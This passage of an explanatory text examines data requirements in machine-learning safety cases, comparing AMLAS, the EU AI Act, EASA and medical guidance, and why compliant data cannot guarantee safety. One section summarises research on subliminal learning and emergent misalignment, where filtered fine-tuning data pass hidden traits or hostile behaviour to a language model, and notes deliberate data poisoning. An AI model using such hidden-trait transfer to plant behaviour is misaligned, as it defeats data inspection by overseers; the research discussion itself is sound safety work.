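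Article 10 also requires providers to give some of the reasoning behind their data. They must state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, assess whether they have enough suitable data, identify gaps, and look for bias. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, quotes the part on biases "likely to affect the health and safety of persons", which shows that the duty covers more than discrimination. Providers must also take account of the geographical setting, so a company using German data for a British product, or the reverse, would have to consider the differences between the two countries.

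Providers could use all this in a justification report. But Article 10 sets its own list of data qualities and does not require providers to argue that data with these qualities makes a safe model possible.

Article 10 affects cars and aircraft only indirectly. The Act leaves them to sectoral laws, but lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. EASA therefore presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 10.

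The Act, as adopted in 2024, set the high-risk rules to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the supporting standards were late. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026) reported that the Commission was also taking comments until 23 June 2026 on draft guidance about which systems count as high-risk.

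One of the late standards, draft prEN 18284 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, concerns the quality and governance of data sets. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. They would then have a strong incentive to do only what the standard lists.

### Medical devices and UK defence

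The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator jointly issued ten principles of good machine-learning practice for medical devices in 2021. Three of them concern data. The data should represent the intended patients, the training and test sets should be independent, and developers should use the best available methods to establish the correct answers. The regulators give age, sex, race and ethnicity as examples of patient characteristics to represent, but developers have to decide which are relevant to their device.

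In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that went further, recommending that companies seeking approval explain how their data represent the intended patients and describe the data's limitations. This comes close to requiring a justification, although the explanation is mainly about the data a company has, not the requirements it wrote beforehand. In England, NHS Digital's supplement follows AMLAS, so a developer using the supplement has to justify the data requirements as well as meet them.

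UK defence relies on safety cases more than on lists of data properties. Its general safety standard, Defence Standard 00-056, has no such list for machine learning. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers AI projects throughout their lives. When a safety case relies on an ML component, a reviewer can reasonably ask for the reasons behind the component's data requirements, because the safety argument depends on them.

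### The lists compared

The table matches each list to the four AMLAS kinds of data requirement. The match is approximate because the same word can mean different things in different documents.

| Source | Relevance | Completeness | Accuracy | Balance | Outside the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Temporality, in part | Completeness | Accuracy, correctness, integrity | Representativeness | Independence, traceability, verifiability |
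| EASA, Issue 02 | Relevance, timeliness, format, resolution | Completeness | Accuracy, annotation quality, integrity | Representativeness | Origin, traceability, independence |
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Relevance, timeliness | Completeness, diversity | Accuracy, precision | Balance, representativeness | Consistency, traceability, auditability and others |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Relevant; suited to the setting of use | Complete in view of the intended purpose | Free of errors to the best extent possible | Sufficiently representative | Origin, assumptions, examination for bias, known gaps |
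| Joint medical principles | Data from the intended patients | Relevant patient characteristics represented | Best available methods for correct answers | No fixed proportions | Independence |

ISO/PAS 8800, EASA's guidance and the medical principles all include independence between data sets, which AMLAS handles outside its data argument. To satisfy any of these documents, a team using AMLAS would have to take its evidence on hidden verification data from another part of the safety case.

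The name of a data property is not a reliable guide to what it covers. ISO/PAS 8800 has no property called relevance, but Abbaspour and colleagues define its completeness very broadly, as covering the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances to the data, with all metadata filled in. EASA's suggested method treats relevance as a combination of completeness and representativeness. A company selling to both the automotive and aviation industries could use one data set, but copying the headings from one report to the other would be risky.

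### A fixed checklist or an argued requirement

A legal duty on data quality applies to the data itself, whereas a safety argument covers the whole system. Suppose a hospital gives every woman a reliable blood test for kidney injury, whatever the model predicts. A safety case might then justify using a model trained on few women, because the test would catch the cases the model missed. Under Article 10, the provider would still have to address the shortage of women in the data, because the model is intended for use on women too. An unconvincing safety argument has to be improved before a reviewer will accept it, while a provider that breaches Article 10 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

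The best argument for a fixed checklist is that different auditors are likely to reach the same result. An auditor can count 2,200 frames without knowing how the detector works, and can compare the counts across ten suppliers. Checklists also protect against forgetfulness and persuasive writing. If a checklist had required the number of women in the kidney model's data, the imbalance would have been hard to miss, however good the rest of the report was.

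A fixed number cannot suit every hazard, however. If a detector finds the target in all of 2,200 separate, randomly chosen encounters, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.14% on its miss rate. That is far more testing than SMIRK needs, since 42 such encounters would be enough to support its limit of 7%. But it is far too little for the warning system on Pai's taxiing aircraft, which is allowed to miss a no-entry sign at most twice in 10,000 encounters. Demonstrating that directly would take about 15,000 encounters without a miss.

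A data requirement justified by argument starts from the tolerable failure rate and the conditions that cause failures. It can also address a hazard that nobody considered when writing the standard. However, writing and reviewing the argument takes expert time, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether it succeeds. A company also has an obvious motive to argue that the data it already owns is enough. Without a minimum list for comparison, a regulator may find it hard to tell whether the company set the requirement to address the hazard or to save money.

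The two approaches work well together if the questions come from the checklist and the developer has to argue for the answers. EASA's guidance already works roughly this way, since applicants should validate the requirements they write under its minimum list. The agency told aviation authorities in 2026 that the themes of its framework were most useful together, not "as separate checklists". It also wants the effort to match the risk, so a low-risk tool could rely mostly on the list, while a landing system would need a full argument.

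A checklist is also an easy way to pass on what earlier projects learned. After SMIRK, for example, it could include an item on checking coverage in each data set separately. Teams would still need an argument to decide which groups to look for.

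## Why data that meet every requirement cannot guarantee safety

In explaining the sufficiency claim, Hawkins and colleagues say that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will satisfy the ML safety requirements. An argument that a car is safe because its data are sufficient needs several more premises. Developers have to find one of the good models that the data allow, and tests have to show that it is good. The model has to stay good when the roads change, and nothing outside the three data sets can have shaped it in a harmful way. Any of these premises can be false even though the data meet every requirement.

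### Many models from one data set

Training a neural network involves chance. The computer usually starts from random weights, which are the network's adjustable numbers, and shows it the examples in random order. A number called the random seed fixes both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much the seed can matter. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large public set of photographs. The data, code and settings were identical, and only the seed differed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another collection of pictures, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times. Then they tested all 80 networks on ordinary photographs and on heavily altered ones:

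| Test pictures | ResNet-50, average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT, average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 95% of ResNet-50 networks trained this way would score between 75.7% and 76.1% on ordinary pictures, but anywhere from 15% to 24% on pixelated ones. Scores on ordinary pictures also gave little indication of which networks would score best on altered ones. Every confidence interval for the correlation between ordinary and altered scores included zero, although 50 networks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

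D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. The data argument would be the same for all 50 ResNet-50 networks.

These alterations were severe, and a classifier with 20% accuracy would not be used in a car. A medical example from the same paper is closer to practice. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera not represented in the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of pictures from that camera did not easily explain the difference. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. A relevance requirement for pictures from all five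 cameras would probably have helped, but only if someone had thought to include it.

To study where these differences come from, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 models and varied one source of chance at a time. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that fit the data about equally well. Changing the starting weights often produced fewer models with near-best scores than changing the order of the examples did, but those models disagreed with one another more. Some models also gave the same answer while apparently relying on different features of the input. A team therefore cannot tell from similar scores how interchangeable its models are.

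Differences between seeds also make model comparisons less reliable. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations based on medical imaging to show that these differences raise the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) propose three ways to reduce disagreement among good models: correcting labels that none of them can reproduce, fixing local biases with validation data, and adjusting pairs of models in regions where they differ. Agreement is useful if a hospital replaces its model and wants patients to get consistent answers. It is weaker evidence of safety, because 100 models trained without any pictures of snow could all give the same wrong answer for a snowy scene.

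In a safety case, verification results therefore apply only to the set of weights that was tested. If a company loses those weights and retrains the detector on exactly the same pictures, it has a new model and needs to repeat the verification.

### Shortcuts that no requirement named

A model can pass its tests and then fail in use by chance, or because it relied on a clue that is no longer there. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they thought cancerous, so the marks were a good clue to the diagnosis. In use, the model is supposed to help doctors decide whether a lesion is cancerous, so they may not have marked it yet.

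Such pictures could meet sensible requirements of all four kinds. They show real patients, they can cover every skin type and stage of disease with correct labels, and half can show cancer. Collecting more pictures from the same clinics would only make the ink look more dependable. The doctor who drew the marks may have known things that the picture does not show, so a model may need to use the ink to get the best possible score on these data.

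In other cases the pictures contain everything a model needs, but a shortcut is one of several solutions that score equally well. Chance can then determine which one the model learns. The same researchers trained five copies of BERT, a language model, with different random seeds and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All the models did about equally well on the standard test but differed substantially in how much they relied on gender stereotypes, for instance by rating a sentence about a doctor as more similar to one about a man than to one about a woman.

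The team has to change the data to fix the ink problem, perhaps by photographing lesions before anyone marks them. With BERT, it can keep the data and look for a copy of the model without the fault.

Simulated data can also create shortcuts. Hawkins and colleagues discuss a model that separates safe from hazardous situations. Its simulated examples include a higher proportion of hazards, because real hazards are difficult to record, and they contain small flaws that real pictures lack. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated scenes, 80% of them hazardous, and 1,000 real scenes, 5% of them hazardous. A model that used the flaws to call every simulated scene hazardous and every real scene safe would be right in 1,750 of the 2,000 cases. On a real road it would be right 95% of the time but miss every hazard.

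A team that suspects a shortcut can write a requirement against it, such as equal proportions of hazards in the real and simulated scenes. The team can also test for the shortcut by changing one thing in a picture. For example, if digitally removing ink from a picture changes the diagnosis, the model is using the ink. Neither method finds a shortcut that nobody suspects.

### Choices made during training

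Developers make many decisions that the data requirements do not cover, including which loss training minimises. The loss is usually an average over all examples, so training can make a model worse on a rare case if it slightly improves the model on many others. Suppose a change to the weights lowers the loss by 0.01 on each of 999 ordinary pictures and raises it by 5 on the one picture of a child stepping out from behind a van. The total loss falls by 4.99, so the change counts as an improvement in training. The model has become worse at finding children, even though the data included the child, as the completeness requirement specified.

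Developers then have to choose among candidate models. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, several models from a large and varied pool satisfy all the safety requirements on the internal test data. They suggest selecting the model with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms, which depends on what each error would make the car do. Hawkins and colleagues describe five models that all reach the minimum accuracy for ten kinds of object, but each does best on a different kind. The right choice may change when the car moves from the countryside into a city.

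Choosing the candidate with the best test score also makes that score misleading. Suppose 20 candidates all truly miss 5% of stop signs, and the internal test has 1,000 signs. Luck alone would make their measured miss rates vary by about 0.7 points. If their errors were independent, the best candidate would typically appear to miss only 3.7%. Real candidates tend to miss the same signs, so the effect would be smaller, but the team should still expect the chosen candidate to do worse on new data than it did on the test.

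The chosen model may also change when it is installed in the car. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library, which stores each weight less precisely. Paterson and colleagues therefore have the team repeat its verification on the car's own hardware. No check on the data could show whether the rounding had made distant signs harder to detect.

### Failures too rare to test for

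By the rule of three, developers need about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure to be 95% confident that a detector fails less than once in 10,000. A test car that passed 50 different stop signs a day would take 600 days to collect them. If the developers then retrained the detector, they would have to start the count again.

A detector that meets the requirement could easily fail this test. Suppose its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed. It would fail 1.5 times on average in 30,000 encounters, and the chance of no failures would be only about 22%. To have a 90% chance of passing, the detector would need a failure rate of about 1 in 285,000. The team could instead plan a longer test that allows some failures, which would take about 47,000 encounters to allow one failure or 63,000 to allow two.

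Testing the difficult conditions separately can reduce the amount of testing needed. If fog accounts for 1% of encounters and all the failures happen in fog, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 means a rate of 1 in 100 in fog. About 300 foggy encounters without a failure would then be enough. But this works only if the team already knows that the detector does not fail in clear weather. To establish that by testing alone, the team would need roughly 30,000 clear encounters.

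This makes the data argument more important than its modest claim suggests. Testers can use a well-researched list of dimensions of variation to identify where failures are likely, which is the only practical way to look for rare ones. An omission from the list, like the missing snow, therefore misleads both developers and testers.

### Changes after collection

Data describe the world at the time somebody recorded it. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people on foot and 20% of people on electric scooters. If scooter riders make up 1% of these people, it misses 1.2% overall. If their share grows to 10%, the overall rate rises to 2.9%, even though the model has not changed and the original data still have every property the team checked.

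The system can also be used in conditions it wasn't built for. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an object classifier trained and verified for good lighting. If it is later installed in a vehicle that drives at dusk, it may fail its safety requirements, even though every claim in its data argument is still true of the daytime images.

A successful model can change the data used to train its next version. If a model predicts kidney injury and doctors treat the patients it flags, the treatment may prevent some of those injuries. The next year's records will then include patients who had the warning signs but stayed well. A model retrained on these records could learn that the signs are harmless, unless the developers account for the treatment.

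### Data that nobody specified

Developers often start from pretrained weights, which somebody else has trained for another task, and train them further on their own data, a step called fine-tuning. The stop-sign team might start from the autonomous truck's network. Paterson and colleagues argue that the scenes a truck encounters are similar enough to give the team a useful head start without compromising the safety requirements.

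A team building a detector for a car could remove every picture filmed from a lorry's cab, because the viewpoint is too high, and then start from weights trained only on such pictures. Some of the detector's behaviour would then come from pictures that the team did not specify and may never have seen.

Under the guidance, the satisfaction claim should cover "all of the data used throughout the lifecycle". If that includes the truck's pretraining pictures, the claim is probably false, since a truck that had driven in Germany would have recorded signs not found in Britain. But the guidance then lists development, test and verification data, which suggests a narrower reading that leaves pretraining data outside the data argument. On that reading, the team can truthfully say that its data meet every requirement while knowing almost nothing about most of the pictures that shaped its model.

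The narrower reading fits the diagram better. It also treats the choice of pretrained weights as a model-learning decision, as Paterson and colleagues do. But the reasons in their example are mainly about faster training. A safety reviewer would want to see how detectors that started from the truck's weights compare, in difficult conditions, with detectors that started from other weights. The team should also check whether the pretraining pictures include any of its verification pictures, since a model that had already learned from them would have an unfair advantage. The team cannot check this if the supplier keeps its data secret.

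Banning pretrained weights would probably make many systems worse. The BiT networks, which started from pretrained weights, were far more accurate on altered pictures than the ResNet-50 networks, although they were also larger. But even though all 30 BiT networks started from the same pretrained weights, their accuracy on pictures with altered contrast varied more than that of the ResNet-50 networks.

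### Traits that pass through harmless data

Research on language models has found cases where even a perfect inspection of the fine-tuning data would not have predicted the result. One of them is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment in detail:

1. They told one copy of a language model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal.
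2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded every answer containing anything but numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the model, the student, on those answers.
5. They put 50 questions, such as which animal it liked best, to the student 100 times each.

Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After the model was fine-tuned on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, up to 50.4% of its answers mentioned them under its default instructions, and up to 97.9% did under different instructions.

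According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the format filter in the 2025 study removed between 23% and 38% of the number data. The trait still passed to the student, even though nobody could have found a reference to wolves in the remaining data. This seems to happen because the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it chooses, and learning to copy those choices pushes a student built from the same model towards that preference. Researchers still disagree about the details.

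Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W*₀ alone and adds a correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are thin matrices, *α* sets the strength of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complicated the correction can be. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights.

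It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a question. The default prompt told the model that it was Qwen, its real name, and another told it that it was ChatGPT. At rank 32 the results for wolves were:

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Prompt during the test | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
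| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |

The last two rows should worry a tester because they describe the same fine-tuned model. Someone who tested only the default prompt would have concluded that the model's answers rarely mention wolves, but with the other prompt nearly every answer mentioned them.

Other follow-ups have found transfer in a wider range of cases. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but can occur between different models if the teacher's questions cover a broad range of subjects. In experiments with 30 favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's trait alone could miss it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement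 Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own answers still acquired a hidden preference through another model's scores for those answers. The researchers detected no transfer when the scoring model had a different origin.

Defences are at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes methods for finding suspicious parts of a data set. If a team has several data sets for the same task and only a minority carry a hidden trait, another method in the paper can stop the model from showing the trait, though the model still learns it from those data sets.

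Emergent misalignment is a different effect, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a language model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the original 2025 experiments, the narrow task was writing computer code with security flaws. An inspector could easily have seen that the code was insecure, but would have had little reason to expect hostile answers to ordinary questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the fine-tuning harms answers to some questions more than others, and that they could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the starting model as well as the fine-tuning data.

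All these experiments concern language models, and most of the traits are harmless, such as having a favourite animal. They are not evidence that a pedestrian detector would pick up hidden traits from its training images. They are relevant when a team uses one model to label or generate data for a second model built on the same pretrained weights. The data generation log should then name the model that produced the data, and the team needs to test the second model's behaviour under the prompts it will receive in use. Attackers can also deliberately corrupt training data in ways that inspecting the content may not reveal.

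### Cars that follow spoken instructions

These findings matter more for a new kind of driving system, the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera pictures and instructions in ordinary language and produces driving actions along with an explanation in words. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose two argument patterns for such systems, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as an order to reverse towards a pedestrian, and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. They applied the patterns to SimLingo, a research system that drives in a simulator, and divided the claims by driving situation, such as overtaking or waiting at a junction.

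Their account of the patterns makes no claim about training data, and none of their planned extensions concerns it. This omission may be partly because they wanted to deal with a hazard that older methods ignore, but it also fits a wider trend. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) review 112 studies and describe a shift from justifying how a system was designed to justifying how it behaves. Developers train generative models on huge, uncurated collections of data and discover many of the models' abilities afterwards, so a list of data requirements written in advance would be hard to apply.

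Safety ultimately depends on behaviour, but an argument from behaviour alone relies entirely on testing. Testing for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 encounters, and choosing them is harder when passengers can phrase an instruction in endless ways. Lee and colleagues add that a supplier may update a model without the system owner's control. Such an update could suddenly invalidate the owner's tests. A company that builds a car on such a model can at least write and justify requirements for its own fine-tuning and verification data, fix the version of the model it uses, and state that it has no argument about the pretraining data.

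### What the rest of the safety case supplies

The data argument is meant to be used alongside other safety arguments, so these gaps do not refute it. Each of the three later stages of AMLAS addresses some of the gaps.

For model learning, developers have to argue that the type of model, its settings and the training process suit the safety requirements. They cite a development log as evidence, which might include, for example, a decision to stop training early to avoid fitting noise. The log records why they chose one candidate out of many, but AMLAS does not require them to report how differently the rejected candidates behaved. That comparison would be easy to add. If ten versions of a detector find every sign in clear weather but give different results in fog, detection in fog needs more attention.

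Independent verification exposes overfitting, lucky test scores and some shortcuts, because the developers have not seen the verification data. It can also measure how robust a network is, as well as count its errors. For example, DeepCert, a method described by Paterson and colleagues, models fog of increasing density and finds the level at which a network stops meeting its requirement. In their illustration, the stop-sign detector fails above a fog level of 0.5, so the team can argue that it is robust if the car will be driven only in thinner fog.

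For some networks, engineers can prove a property mathematically for every input in a region, which no number of tests could do. They have done this for a small network that advises drones how to avoid collisions. But Paterson and colleagues say the methods do not yet scale to many industrial networks. The proven property may also differ greatly from the safety requirement. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof for pixel changes smaller than 0.06 does little to show how a network will perform in rain.

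Monitoring during deployment addresses changes that occur after the data are collected. A car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight can measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark. Software can also compare incoming pictures with the training data and raise an alarm when they differ too much. Paterson and colleagues distinguish this online monitoring from offline monitoring, in which people watch for wider changes that might make the safety requirements out of date. An increase in the number of scooters is one such change, which the software could miss because each scooter may resemble the training data.

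A monitor can introduce hazards too. SMIRK's filter rejected a construction worker whom the detector had found. A light sensor would not detect snow, and a handover to the driver helps only if the driver is ready. Hawkins and colleagues suggest considering automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, before relying on a person.

**System design** can make individual errors harmless. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to predict the model's errors, log them and design the system to stay safe when they happen. For example, if the model stops detecting a pedestrian for a few frames, the car can continue to assume that somebody is there. SMIRK's designers did the reverse and let one rejection cancel every later detection. The car can also use the majority result from several frames. If errors in different frames were independent, a detector that is right in 80% of frames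 would be right 94% of the time with a majority of 5 frames and 99.6% of the time with a majority of 15. But such errors usually aren't independent, as with the taxiing aircraft's camera.

A second sensor can reduce the data needed to show that failures are rare, but only if there is a physical reason for the two sensors to fail separately, such as that darkness affects a camera but not a radar. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1 in 10,000. The team could check each sensor's rate with about 300 samples, but those tests would not show that the misses are unrelated. To test that, the team would have to collect about 300 pedestrians whom the camera had missed and see whether the radar found them, which would take about 30,000 encounters.

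### Safe systems with imperfect data

A system can also be safe even if its data have known faults. JAAD was unsuitable for the car that Gauerhof and colleagues studied partly because most pedestrians in the dataset are much closer than 50 metres, the distance the car needed to stop from 60 km/h. With the same brakes and 1.5 seconds to react, a shuttle limited to 20 km/h would need about 11 metres, 8 to react and 3 to brake. The lack of distant pedestrians would then matter much less, but the team would still have to deal with the lack of fog and umbrellas in the data.

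The shuttle's safety requirements are easier, so its data requirements for distance would be easier too, and its data are not imperfect in that respect. But its lower speed also protects people against faults that nobody has identified. A vehicle at 20 km/h has one-ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 60 km/h, whether it fails to brake because of snow, a learned shortcut or an unlucky random seed. A light sensor protects only against darkness, which somebody must first have identified as a danger.

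Hawkins and colleagues accept that backup from parts of the system without machine learning may reduce what developers have to prove about the model in the safety case. The company then has to choose between collecting rare pictures for years and accepting a slower vehicle, a smaller area or a second sensor. A speed of 20 km/h is reasonable on a hospital campus but would itself be a hazard on a motorway, where the company would need much stronger evidence about both the data and the model.
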